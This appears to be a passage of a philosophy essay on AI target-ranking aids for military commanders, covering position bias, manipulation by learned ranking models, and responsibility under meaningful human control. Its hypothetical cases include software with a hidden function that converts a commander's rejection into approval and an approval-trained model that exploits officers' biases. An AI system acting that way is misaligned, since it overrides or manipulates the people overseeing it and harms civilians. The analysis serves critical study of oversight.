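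If order affects choice, a list meant to copy what the commander would choose anyway may have no order-free choice to copy. Schubert (2015), in *On the ethics of public nudging*, argues that people always rely on their surroundings to form preferences, so critics are wrong to imagine "pure" preferences that a nudge then distorts. Software that learned its order from past approvals could reinforce the effect of order. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) warns that when popular items move up a list, even a small bias toward the top could make a group of AI agents settle on whatever was there early on. Officers might similarly approve one type of target because it came first, and the software would keep putting that type first because officers had approved it. But Schubert's point seems weaker for commanders than for people choosing food, because law,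 orders and training give a commander standards before any list appears.

Hansen and Jespersen also object that the inevitability argument ignores intention. They accept that any layout may influence people by accident, but they reserve the word "nudge" for deliberate influence, because responsibility for an influence depends on whether someone intended it. In the passages Collins quotes, Hausman and Welch grant that shaping choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it. But they maintain that calculated shaping imposes one agent's will on another, even when the choice would have been just as distorted without it.

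Two armies could use targeting software with the same weight of 0.4, one because an engineer entered it during testing and nobody changed it, the other because a contractor found that officers approved more strikes with it. Both commanders see the targets listed as A, C, B, but only the second can complain of being used. That is a real difference between the commanders, though the families above the ammunition store are in the same danger in both cases. The difference also may not last, because once the first army learns that its officers favor whatever is at the top, leaving the number alone becomes a decision that someone has to answer for. The inevitability argument seems right on this point.

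### What "neutral" could mean

Part of the dispute is about what "neutral" means. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which sets standards for judging whether AI answers are politically neutral, concludes that neutrality depends on context and has no single measure. At least four senses of the word are relevant to a target list.

In the strictest sense, a target list is presented neutrally if the presentation has no effect on the commander's choice. No useful list could meet this standard, and nobody should want one to. If the file on target C shows children waiting outside the shops, that should affect the decision.

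A target list could be neutral in the sense that it favors no outcome. Fisher and colleagues point out that this is hard to verify, because outsiders can't fully know intentions and consequences are uncertain. Even a list that treats every target alike favors striking over waiting, though adding a row for "none of these" might help a little.

Equal prominence is easier to check. Every nomination gets the same size, color and amount of detail, and none has a better position. But equal prominence can mislead if one nomination rests on this morning's footage and another on a three-year-old record.

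In the last sense, the commander sets the weights. The list then has a slant, but it is one that the commander chose.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest another standard, under which a neutral answer to a political question wins as much approval as possible from opposing sides while keeping their approval equal. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues. Answers with a short paragraph for each side did well, and approval differed between the sides by less than 5 percent on average. An army could similarly ask cautious and aggressive officers whether they would accept the same layout for a target list. Their agreement would be useful, but it would not include the views of the people who live above the ammunition store.

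### What shuffling, parallel rankings and unranked pools cost

Random order gives every nomination an equal chance at each position. Suppose that being first raises a target's chance of approval by 6 percentage points. With *w* fixed at 0.4, A is always first and gets all 6 points. On a shuffled list, each of the three nominations gets 2 points on average, but on any given morning one of them still gets all 6. Random order therefore evens out the advantage only over many lists, and people living near the first target on today's list would still face the added risk. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about language models, which could be neutral on average but biased in a specific instance. Thaler and Sunstein call random order "in one sense neutral", but object that if each school shuffled its food, children at some schools would eat worse than children at others.

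Shuffling takes no extra time, but it makes worse use of the commander's limited time. Suppose there are twelve nominations and the commander can open five files. A launcher that is about to fire would be near the top of a good ranking, so the commander would see its file. On a shuffled list, the chance of seeing it is 5 in 12, or about 42 percent. Random order may be more useful as a test. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* used it to detect position bias and found the bias was stronger in humans than in AI agents. An army could shuffle lists during exercises to find out how much a target's position on the list affects its officers' choices.

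Several rankings side by side would work well for A, B and C. With one column for each of the three weights in the table, the commander sees three different leaders and can easily see that the order depends on a judgment. The columns also show that C is never last, which is true at any weight. But someone has to choose the weights, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would put A first every time, making a contestable choice look like a robust result. Fisher and colleagues describe similar problems with AI answers that present several viewpoints: no answer can include every view, long answers overload people, and weak views gain credibility when presented beside strong ones. A column with a *w* of zero would present disregard for civilians as one reasonable option among several. Reading the columns also takes time, since twelve nominations in three orders give the commander 36 entries to compare before opening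 any files.

An unranked pool, such as identical markers on a map, comes closest to equal prominence, although a map still has a center. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, study a mathematical model in which an algorithm narrows a set of items and a person picks one of those that remain. Suppose that C is the right choice. The software ranks the targets A, C, B and shows the commander the first two without their order. The commander would have ranked all three B, C, A, and so picks C. Either of them alone would have chosen wrongly. The commander can also reject the software's first choice when it is correct. But Donahue and colleagues prove that if the two are equally accurate and judge independently, showing two items gives a better chance of finding the best one than either has alone.

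The result reverses if the person treats the algorithm's order as the truth, and the pair then does worse than the algorithm alone, however many items the algorithm shows. In simulations with partial anchoring, where the order only partly sways the person's judgment, the pair could still do better than the algorithm alone if the effect was weak or the shortlist short. This is a reason to hide the ranking until the commander has formed a view, but a limited one, because the model assumes that one item is best, whereas the best of A, B and C depends on *w*. The person in the model must also pick an item, while a commander can refuse all three.

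Time limits the size of the pool. At four minutes a file, reviewing three nominations takes 12 minutes and reviewing 51 takes almost three and a half hours. Any pool small enough to study has already been through a cut-off, so only the targets that passed it are presented with equal prominence.

Letting the commander set *w* before the list appears takes perhaps a minute. Setting it afterwards is riskier, because a commander who wants to strike A can lower the weight until A comes first. The weight is also hard to choose. Few officers could say whether they mean 0.6 or 0.7, yet the difference moves B from a tie for last place to the top. If the software suggests a starting value, many commanders will probably keep it, and the weight will still reflect the designer's judgment.

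Commanders in neighboring districts might also choose different weights, so that the same kind of building ranks first on one side of a road and last on the other. An army could prevent the worst cases by setting a minimum weight for civilian risk. Civilians would have good reason to welcome that, even though whoever set the minimum would then be making part of the value judgment.

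## Manipulation without a manipulator

A contractor who keeps a weight of 0.4 because officers then approve more strikes is using those officers. But the same ranking can arise without anyone choosing it. A ranking model is a program that learns from past examples how to put items in order, and its training may settle on whatever order won the most approvals. That ranking then steers the commander much as the contractor's did, though nobody meant it to. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation, because the best-known definitions refer to the manipulator's mental state.

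### Why the best-known accounts need a mind

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone who operates another person's levers, which are belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the facts. A manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals, which doesn't require lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job so that she will be too anxious to argue about whose family to visit for the holidays. An intelligence officer could do the same by bringing up yesterday's casualties just before showing the commander a doubtful nomination.

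Graff (2025) points out in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that the ideals relevant to manipulation are those the influencer accepts. An officer who honestly believes a farm truck is a rocket launcher and puts it at the top of the list has made a mistake but has not manipulated anyone. With a ranking model, there is no attempt to mislead and nobody whose ideals could serve as the measure.

Marcia Baron instead treats manipulativeness as a flaw of character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), she considers it a vice of excess, which consists in steering other people too much, in the wrong ways or toward the wrong ends. The opposite vice is failing to step in when one should, for instance by letting a drunk guest drive home. Baron later added that a manipulator need not plan to mislead anyone. Someone can manipulate just by wanting their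 way and being reckless about how they get it, perhaps without realizing it. This condition is easier to meet, but it still requires someone who wants something from the commander.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. They think it disrupts people's "self-authorship", because the victims act for reasons they can't recognize. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation can be open. In an example Klenk takes from Moti Gorin, a worker keeps drinking in front of a recovering alcoholic who is a rival for promotion, and makes no secret of why. Klenk also thinks the definition encourages the wrong remedy. If manipulation had to be hidden, an army could claim to have ended it just by warning its officers. But even if Susser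 and colleagues are right that manipulation must be hidden, a ranking model doesn't fit their definition, because nobody intended its influence, however well hidden it may be.

Graff considers whether the intention might instead lie with the company that built the program, its individual employees, or the algorithm itself. Most philosophers reduce a group's intentions to those of its members, and companies control their public statements too tightly for outsiders to infer much from them. Looking to individual employees is also difficult, because an organization may be able to foresee a harm that no single member could. For example, an engineer might know what data the model learned from and an instructor at the staff college might know what sways tired officers, but the two may never meet. Whether software can have intentions is so controversial that Graff advises critics not to rest their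 case on it.

### Accounts that drop or weaken intention

Simply removing intention from the definition of manipulation would make the definition too broad. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a summary of work by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and three co-authors, gives the hypothetical example of Daniel, who has been sober for three months. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has not manipulated Daniel, even though seeing the stranger's face bypassed his reasoning.

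Pepp and her co-authors therefore add a condition. An influence that bypasses someone's reasoning is manipulation only if it occurs partly *because* it tends to have that effect. Their main example is an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them. It ends up showing extreme-right propaganda, which holds the attention of people who like it and of people it horrifies. The engineer never foresaw this, but the videos appear partly because they keep people watching, whereas the stranger's appearance isn't caused by its effect on Daniel.

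Klenk's own proposal, in its 2021 version, is that people act manipulatively if they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals that person's reasons for it. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces the aim with a function. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel, for example, has the function of locking customers in, even if no designer intended that. On this account, which Klenk calls the indifference view, an influence is manipulative when the wish to reveal reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. Even someone who gives good arguments can then be manipulating people, like the politician in Gorin's example who reasons carefully with voters only because she expects this to win the election.

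Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, focuses on the victim rather than the manipulator, and holds that behavior is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Theשׁ words "in the right way" are meant to handle cases like one from Enoch, in which a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains a piano, and she comes to love playing it. The kidnapping led to her passion, but she might have developed it in any room with a piano, so it isn't a product of manipulation. Since injustices can arise without a culprit, people can be manipulated without a manipulator. Klenk applies this even to low underpasses that keep some of a city's residents from reaching the public beach. That use of the word seems too broad, because the underpass blocks those residents and needn't influence their judgment.

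Graff does not rely on the word "manipulation". On what he calls the autonomy risk view, it is wrong to influence someone in a way that predictably puts their autonomy at risk if the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares this to negligence. A housing company whose building collapses on its tenants is at fault whatever it intended, and someone who exposes workers to asbestos has wronged them even before anyone can show that a particular worker fell ill. Graff agrees with much of what Pepp and her co-authors say, but he doubts that their test can be used in practice, because it is often impossible to explain why a complex model produced a particular output.

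Graff considers people autonomous when they can act for good reasons and their decisions fit their wider commitments. His cases all come from social media, but both conditions also matter to a commander.

### Two aids with the same screen

Suppose an army tests two targeting aids that have the same layout and labels and both show a priority score. Engineers trained one, the approval model, on records of which past nominations commanders had approved. They trained the other, the confirmation model, on records of which past nominations analysts had later confirmed as lawful military targets.

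Some of the past nominations came with sharp close-up video and others with only a radar trace. Commanders approved 70 percent of the video nominations and 40 percent of the radar ones. When analysts checked them all, they confirmed 50 percent of the video nominations and 80 percent of the radar ones. Sharp video evidently impressed commanders, though in these records the cases with video were weaker. Given one nomination of each kind, the approval model ranks the video nomination first and the confirmation model ranks the radar nomination first.

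Suppose that on a hundred such mornings a busy commander considers only the top entry. The commander approves each kind at the old rate and, within each kind, is no better than chance at telling real targets from false ones. With the approval model, the commander orders 70 strikes, 35 of which hit something that was not a lawful target. With the confirmation model, the commander orders 40 strikes, 8 of which are wrong. The commander therefore hits three more real targets with the approval model, 35 against 32, but makes 27 more mistakes.

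An inspector looking only at the screens would find no difference between the two aids. Removing colored labels or checked boxes wouldn't help either, because the problem is which nomination comes first. A bad interface can still undermine a good list, but here the gap between 35 mistakes and 8 comes entirely from the training objective, the result that the engineers set the program to predict or maximize.

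The accounts disagree about the two aids. The last column of the table adds a developer who supplies the approval model and earns a fee from the army for each approved target.

| Account | Approval model | Confirmation model | Approval model, developer paid per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle | No manipulation | No manipulation | Manipulation if the developer thinks the video misleads |
| Baron | None, unless someone was reckless in pursuit of approvals | No manipulation | Manipulation, if the developer didn't care how approvals came about |
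| Susser and colleagues | Hidden, but not intended | No manipulation | Manipulation if the developer secretly exploits the weakness for video |
| Pepp and co-authors | Manipulation | No manipulation | Manipulation |
| Klenk, indifference view | Manipulation | Unclear | Manipulation |
| Klenk, injustice view | Manipulation if the army owes commanders accurate advice | Usually none | Same as without the payment |
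| Graff | Wrongful risk | Much lower risk | Wrongful risk |

The case for applying Pepp and her co-authors' test to the approval model is stronger if engineers keep retraining it on how commanders respond to its own lists. A ranking that wins approvals then survives because it wins them. A model that engineers fitted once to old records is closer to a record of what officers used to like. Either way, Graff's worry about explanation seems less serious here than on social media, because the army can look up what the model's training rewarded, even if nobody can say why the truck came fourth today.

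The confirmation model is a hard case for the indifference view. The model's order follows something that bears directly on whether to strike, so a high position gives the commander a reason of sorts. But the engineers chose the order because it was accurate, and they may never have asked whether it showed the commander anything. Klenk acknowledges that the view still needs a fuller account of what it takes to reveal reasons, and that it risks classifying too many AI systems as manipulative. Klenk suggests comparing the chosen method with the one a person would choose to reveal reasons. Even the confirmation model might fail this test if it shows a score without the radar trace.

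Graff's condition about commitments identifies a danger that the numbers don't measure. In his main example, an algorithm learns that a user called Alice clicks on concert advertisements when she feels insecure in the evening, and she keeps going out instead of learning French, which she had planned to do. She has a reason to go each time, even though the overall pattern isn't her own. An approval model that knows the time of day and the latest casualty reports could learn that commanders approve riskier strikes in the hours after losing soldiers, and then list such targets first during those hours. Each target might be a real launcher, and the commander could cite a sound military reason for every strike. Over a month, though, the strikes might not fit the commander's settled view of how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

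The confirmation model can still be unsafe, even though its objective sounds better. In practice, analysts learn most about the targets that forces struck, which are the ones commanders approved. If analysts also treat a commander's approval as evidence that the target was real, the confirmation model gradually becomes another approval model. Even a confirmed military target may have been unlawful to attack because of the civilians nearby.

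### The developer paid per approval

Paying the developer for each approved target gives someone a motive to increase approvals, but whether this leads to manipulation also depends on what the developer believes and knows. On Noggle's account, there is no manipulation if the developer sincerely believes that commanders approve good nominations and reject bad ones, since more approvals would then mean a better product. If the developer notices the effect of the video and keeps quiet about it, that is manipulation. If the developer never checks because the money is coming in, Baron's combination of intent and recklessness fits best.

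The developer could also deliver the confirmation model because it expects honest lists to earn the most in the long run. Like Gorin's politician, this developer gives people good reasons only because that works, so the indifference view implies manipulation. Pepp and her co-authors' test suggests the opposite, provided that the list doesn't bypass the commander's judgment. It would be strange to tell the commander that this list is manipulative while an identical one from a salaried engineer is not. The payment matters more for what happens next year, because the developer will have a reason to supply weaker nominations if officers start to approve them.

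### Whether intention makes a difference to authorship

Suppose a commander approves the video nomination and, when an investigator asks why, can say only that the picture was very clear. That answer is equally poor whether a contractor or a training run put the video first on the list. Whether the decision reflects the commander's own values and reasons depends on what moved the commander, and the history of the list matters only insofar as it affects that. An unintended influence can therefore reduce the commander's authorship of the decision as much as an intended one.

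Susser and colleagues would probably see a difference, because a manipulator's target serves someone else's ends. The contractor may share in the decision, but the commander's part in it doesn't grow just because nobody else planned the rest.

Whether the influence adapts matters more. A forgotten weight of 0.4 always tilts the list the same way, so a commander who learns of it can correct for it from then on. A contractor who watches the approvals will adjust the list in response to that correction, and retraining a model every week will do the same. If officers stop trusting sharp video, the next version of the model may rank first whatever else gets approvals. In this respect learned influence resembles intended influence, even though no one planned it.

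Even so, calling the list manipulative doesn't prove that a particular approval wasn't the commander's own. On some mornings both models will produce the same list in the same order. A commander who then opens the footage and sees the launcher fire has the same reason to strike with either model, and is equally the author. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so only empirical tests can establish a loss of autonomy. An army could run such a test by showing officers the same objects with and without sharp video that adds no information. If approvals rise with the video, it is influencing officers without giving them a reason to strike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people have examined whether everyday manipulation makes its victims less responsible for what they do.

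The condition that the influence on a commander must not be manipulative should therefore not be read as meaning that manipulation requires a culprit. If it did, the approval model would satisfy the condition on several accounts, even with 35 mistaken strikes. Graff's view is better because it needs no culprit, but his requirement that someone could have refrained bears on whether the army did wrong, not on authorship. If an army had no records except past approvals and urgently needed some kind of list, it might have an excuse for using the approval model, but the commander would be no more the author of the strikes.

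## Responsibility when the alternatives were never shown

A target list can contain nothing misleading and still leave out the best target. Suppose rocket crews in the district take their orders from the command post in the apartment block. A radio mast on an empty hill relays those orders, and destroying it would silence the crews for the night just as well. The mast scored 0.37, just under the cut-off of about 0.40, so the commander never heard of it and approved a strike on the apartment block. The commander later tells an investigator, sincerely, that there was nothing else to hit.

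The principle of alternate possibilities, which most philosophers once took for granted, seems to support this excuse. Under it, people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. His argument also helps identify which missing alternatives matter.

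### Frankfurt's case of Jones and Black

Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, Jones panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone, so he is hardly responsible for the action. In another, Jones takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks this calmer Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. Neither Jones would have resisted the threat, but the panicking Jones is excused because the threat made him act.

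A critic could reply that Jones was always free to defy the threat and suffer for it. Frankfurt therefore introduces Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to show his hand. Black watches Jones make up his mind. If Jones were about to decide otherwise, Black would step in, perhaps by manipulating his brain, and make him decide and act as Black wishes. As it turns out, Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. The argument runs as follows:

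1. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it.
2. Black never stepped in, so his readiness played no part in what Jones did or why.
3. A fact that plays no part in explaining an action has no bearing on responsibility for it.
4. So Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, and the principle is false.

Frankfurt proposes instead that people are not responsible for an action if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. He adds in a footnote that a machine programmed to do what Black does could take Black's place.

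### Three commanders and one test

Frankfurt's reasoning suggests testing whether the person would still have done the same thing for the same reasons if nothing had removed the alternative.

In the *blocked rejection* case, the commander sees the rocket launcher in the orchard firing on a town and approves a strike. A hidden function in the software would have turned any rejection into an approval, but it never ran. The commander would have approved the same strike for the same reason without the function, so it can't serve as an excuse.

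In the case of the *harmless omission*, there is no hidden function. The commander approves the strike on the launcher, again because of the footage, while 39 candidates remain below the cut-off. None of them would have changed the commander's mind. This commander was free to reject the launcher, so the principle of alternate possibilities was satisfied all along. But Frankfurt's reasoning also answers the narrower complaint that the commander couldn't have picked one of the 39. (Whether an autonomous choice needs a certain range of options, as Raz held, is a separate matter.)

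The *missing mast* case is different because the commander would have struck the hill if the mast had been on the screen, and the families in the apartment block would have lived. The omission is part of the reason the strike happened, so the second premise is false here and Frankfurt's argument no longer supports holding the commander responsible.

The commander still bears some blame, because refusing to strike anything was possible. The commander judged that stopping the rockets was worth the deaths upstairs, and has to answer for that judgment. But nobody showed the commander the comparison between the apartment block and the hill, so it would be unfair to treat the approval as a choice between them.

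The excuse also rests as much on ignorance as on inability, since a drone may have been in range of the mast the whole time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) treats knowledge as a separate condition on responsibility, but it also describes a stricter version of the principle, from Michael McKenna, that combines the two. On that version, an alternative counts only if it would have been reasonable, from the person's own point of view, to consider it. Striking a mast the commander had never heard of would not count, however easy it was to hit.

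The test may be hard to apply. Frankfurt admits it would be difficult to know whether the threat or the earlier decision moved Jones, and a commander under investigation has a motive to say that the mast would have changed the decision. A note written at the time would help. "Only way to stop the fire tonight" suggests that the omission mattered, whereas "launcher firing on town" gives a reason that would probably still have applied if the list had been longer.

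### What the critics' objections change

Software weakens some critics' objection that Frankfurt's cases are too fantastic to tell us much about ordinary responsibility. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) mentions support systems that keep human overseers from taking dangerous actions. A system could similarly keep a commander from rejecting its recommendations, though for a much worse purpose.

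Another objection is that even Jones had a small alternative, or "flicker of freedom". He could have failed to do *on his own* what Black wanted, so that Black had to force him. Frankfurt's defenders reply that becoming Black's puppet is not the kind of alternative that could make anyone responsible. The commander in the blocked rejection had a better alternative, which was to decide against the strike and press "reject". This was possible because the hidden function changes what the software passes on, not what happens in anyone's brain. The commander is like the man in John Locke's example who wakes up in a locked room with a person he longed to see, and gladly stays. He can't leave, but he could decide to leave and try the door. Strictly speaking, then, the blocked rejection makes only the strike unavoidable, so it doesn't refute the principle as applied to the decision.

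The dilemma objection concerns how Black knows when to step in. He needs some early sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign settles the decision in advance, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Philosophers have built elaborate cases to avoid this dilemma, but it matters little here because the hidden function needs no early sign and acts only after the commander presses a button.

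Alvarez (2009), in *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'*, raises the objection that matters most for targeting. Alvarez takes the principle to require only that a person could have refrained, and argues that nobody can cause an action that is both unavoidable and the agent's own. If C presses A's finger against a trigger, C shoots the victim. By the same reasoning, a commander who pressed "reject" would not have approved anything, whatever the record showed. The log could therefore look the same for a strike that was the commander's act and one that was the act of whoever installed the function.

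Alvarez also denies that threats are ever literally irresistible, because refusing remains possible however bad the consequences. The commander who saw only the apartment block could also have refused, so on this reading the principle is satisfied even in the missing mast case. Alvarez thinks satisfying it only raises the question of how responsible a person is, which depends on what they intended, how aware they were of what they were doing, and what influenced them. Alvarez and Frankfurt disagree about the principle, but both would want an investigator to find out why the commander approved.

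### The deaths, and the target nobody chose

Suppose the strike on the launcher also kills a farmer in the orchard. Because of the hidden function, the farmer would have died whatever the commander did. According to one principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapted from Peter van Inwagen, people are responsible for a consequence only if they could have prevented it. Under this principle, the commander would be responsible for approving the strike but not for the death.

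An example from William Rowe suggests that you can be responsible for an outcome you couldn't have prevented. You throw a switch that sends a train down a track where someone has tied up a dog. Unknown to you, another man would have thrown the switch if you hadn't. Rowe holds that you are still responsible for the dog's death. This seems right, because the other man never touched the switch, so if you weren't responsible, nobody would be.

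Omissions are harder. In another of van Inwagen's examples, Bob sees a man being beaten outside his house and decides not to bother calling the police. He doesn't know that every phone in the city is dead. Bob doesn't seem responsible for failing to call, since he couldn't have, but he may be responsible for failing to try. Similarly, the commander is not responsible for failing to choose a mast that never appeared among the options, but may be responsible for not asking whether there was another way to silence the crews, if there was time and someone to ask.

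Frankfurt's test fits Bob badly, because he wouldn't have called on a working phone either. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza once concluded that people can be responsible for an action even when they have no alternative, because they can still guide what they do. They thought an omission leaves nothing to guide, so people are responsible for one only if they could have acted. Fischer and Ravizza later withdrew this claim. One counterexample is Luke, a lazy lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown without considering a rescue. Had he considered it, a fear he didn't know he had would have paralyzed him. Luke still seems responsible for not saving the swimmer, because the fear played no part in his failure to act.

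A commander who doesn't care who lives upstairs resembles both men. This commander looked for no alternative out of indifference, not because the mast was missing. Philosophers may disagree about whether the commander is responsible for sparing the mast, but the failure to look is enough for blame.

### Guidance control and the question of the mechanism

If alternatives do not make people responsible, their responsibility must depend on how they actually came to act. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter first published in 1998, call the control this requires "guidance control". People have it when the process that leads to their action (the "mechanism") is their own and responds to reasons. A learner driver who steers right guides the car, even if an instructor with a second set of controls would otherwise have forced it right.

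The mechanism must be moderately reasons-responsive, which has two parts. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the definitions:

- **Regular receptivity** is about recognizing reasons. There must be possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the person recognizes it. These situations must also form an understandable pattern. Someone who buys a concert ticket for $50, and would see that $5 million is too much but not that $6 million is, doesn't show such a pattern. Neither does a commander who would notice a reason to stop if five children stood by the launcher, but not if six did.
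- **Weak reactivity** is about acting on reasons. A single possible situation is enough, provided that the person recognizes sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza ask for so little because they think a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to all of them, which many critics doubt.

The standard for reactivity is very low for a job like this one. An officer who saw the problem with a hundred bad nominations but refused only one would meet it.

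The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing, on the basis of evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. A commander who knows about the cut-off and works from the list anyway is in a similar position, but one who believes the list is complete has hardly taken responsibility for what it leaves out.

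When a commander uses a targeting aid, it is less clear whether the mechanism is the commander's deliberation or the commander and the software together. Suppose an army runs 20 exercises, each with a safer target somewhere in the district. The commander would pick the safer target in 19 of them if it were shown, but the software shows it in only four. The commander's deliberation is then highly responsive to safer targets, while the commander and the software together respond to them in four exercises at most. If the mechanism is the deliberation, the commander in the missing mast case has guidance control. If it includes the software, the process that led to the strike was barely responsive to the most important fact, which was that a safer target existed.

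Even this blindness might not rule out guidance control as Fischer and Ravizza define it, because they don't require perfect receptivity. The wider mechanism may respond well to children, schools and hospitals, and miss only safer substitutes. Todd and Tognazzini present this kind of gap as a flaw in the account. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't see this about yours. His mechanism passes the general test, yet it seems unfair to blame him. Todd and Tognazzini would also require the mechanism to be receptive to the *actual* reason. There must be a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the person recognizes it.

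This improves the account but doesn't settle what the mechanism is. If the mechanism is the commander's deliberation, such a situation exists, because a staff officer might have mentioned the mast. No such situation exists if the mechanism includes software with a fixed cut-off that always excludes the mast.

The wider reading can also give a commander too much credit. Suppose the software removes every target near a school, and the commander approves whatever is left without looking. The commander and the software together respond to the presence of schools, but the commander alone does not. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) gives a related counterexample in which someone acts through a responsive process and has taken responsibility for it, yet still seems to fall short of guiding the action. So authorship requires the commander's own deliberation to be responsive. Whether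 the whole arrangement responds to reasons is a separate question, though it matters at least as much to the people in the apartment block.

### Tracking, tracing and whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adopt the wider reading in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They treat operators, software and interfaces as one decision-making system and turn the two parts of guidance control into conditions for meaningful human control.

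Applied to meaningful human control, reasons-responsiveness becomes a requirement called tracking, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He held that knowledge requires a belief that would have been different if the facts had been different. A reliable method for detecting children at a target would indicate children if they were there, and would not if they weren't. A program can give correct results without meeting this standard. One learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system under meaningful human control must track people's relevant moral reasons as well as the facts. If the commander would spare the apartment block on learning of a safer target, a list that can't show the safer target fails to track that reason, even if every label on it is correct.

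The tracing condition, which adapts the idea of ownership, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. These two kinds of understanding can end up in different people. The engineers may know that the cut-off hides safer targets but think that strikes are the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility for strikes but thinks the list is complete. Nobody then satisfies the condition, although a human approved every strike.

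Tracing can also lead back to whoever narrowed the options. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall the story of Jim, who is ordered by a captain to pick one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will be. Following the philosopher Frances Kamm, they place responsibility for the threat with the captain, whom they call the "choice architect". Unlike Jim, the commander may not know that anyone has narrowed the choice, so their example of an automated cockpit may be more useful. Pilots should check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should not make this check unduly difficult. Similarly, a commander could ask before the operation whether the aid can show safer ways to achieve the same effect.

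Both conditions remain in use. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies them to people working with swarms in crisis management, and requires teams to separate moral tasks, which belong to humans, from technical ones that machines can take over. Setting the weight on civilian harm is a moral task that can easily be mistaken for a technical one.

A system can also track some of a person's reasons and miss others. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons on a scale from proximal, such as a driver's intention to turn right, to distal, such as plans and social norms. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot drove into a truck and killed its driver. The car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, so it tracked his proximal intentions, but it failed to track his more distal aim of arriving safely. *Anticipatory Human Oversight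 of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a system can track proximal reasons flawlessly and still fail to track distal ones. In the missing mast case, the approve button works perfectly but doesn't serve the commander's aim of stopping the rockets with as few deaths as possible.

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that meaningful human control requires systems to track normative reasons, since even people under hypnosis act on motivating ones. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favor of acting, while a motivating reason is what moves someone to act. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, but the sky stays clear, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. The approval model was trained on what commanders had approved, so it tracked their motivating reasons, including sharp video, which was no reason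 to strike.

This makes it unclear whose reasons the system tracks. Some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, hold that all reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. The lives of the families upstairs would then give the engineer, the commander and the general the same reason to spare the building. A system that tracked this reason would track everyone's, so we couldn't use tracking to identify which of them is responsible. The problem may be smaller in war than elsewhere, because some military duties, such as the duty to take precautions before ordering an attack, seem to belong to particular people. Kozlovski adds that reasons sometimes don't settle a choice, which is a problem for both conditions.

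Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracking concern only how the system behaves, and to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. But tracing requires just one suitable person anywhere in the chain, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that the reasons a system tracks may be those of designers or lawmakers. A strike could therefore be under meaningful human control without the commander being its author. To be the one in control, the commander must at least have what Veluwenkamp says humans "in the loop" need, which is enough information to judge whether the system's recommendation is correct. A screen that shows the apartment block but not the mast doesn't provide that information.

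## How many options, and which, an autonomous choice needs

The commander who approved the strike on the apartment block was missing one option, the radio mast. The philosopher Joseph Raz asked more generally what range of options people need to be autonomous. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, quotes Raz's description of an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". What that life might have been matters as well as what it is.

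Raz sets three conditions for autonomy: certain mental abilities, such as being able to plan; an adequate range of options; and independence from coercion and manipulation. A clear-headed officer whom nobody coerces or manipulates can still have too few options, or the wrong ones.

### The man in the pit and the hounded woman

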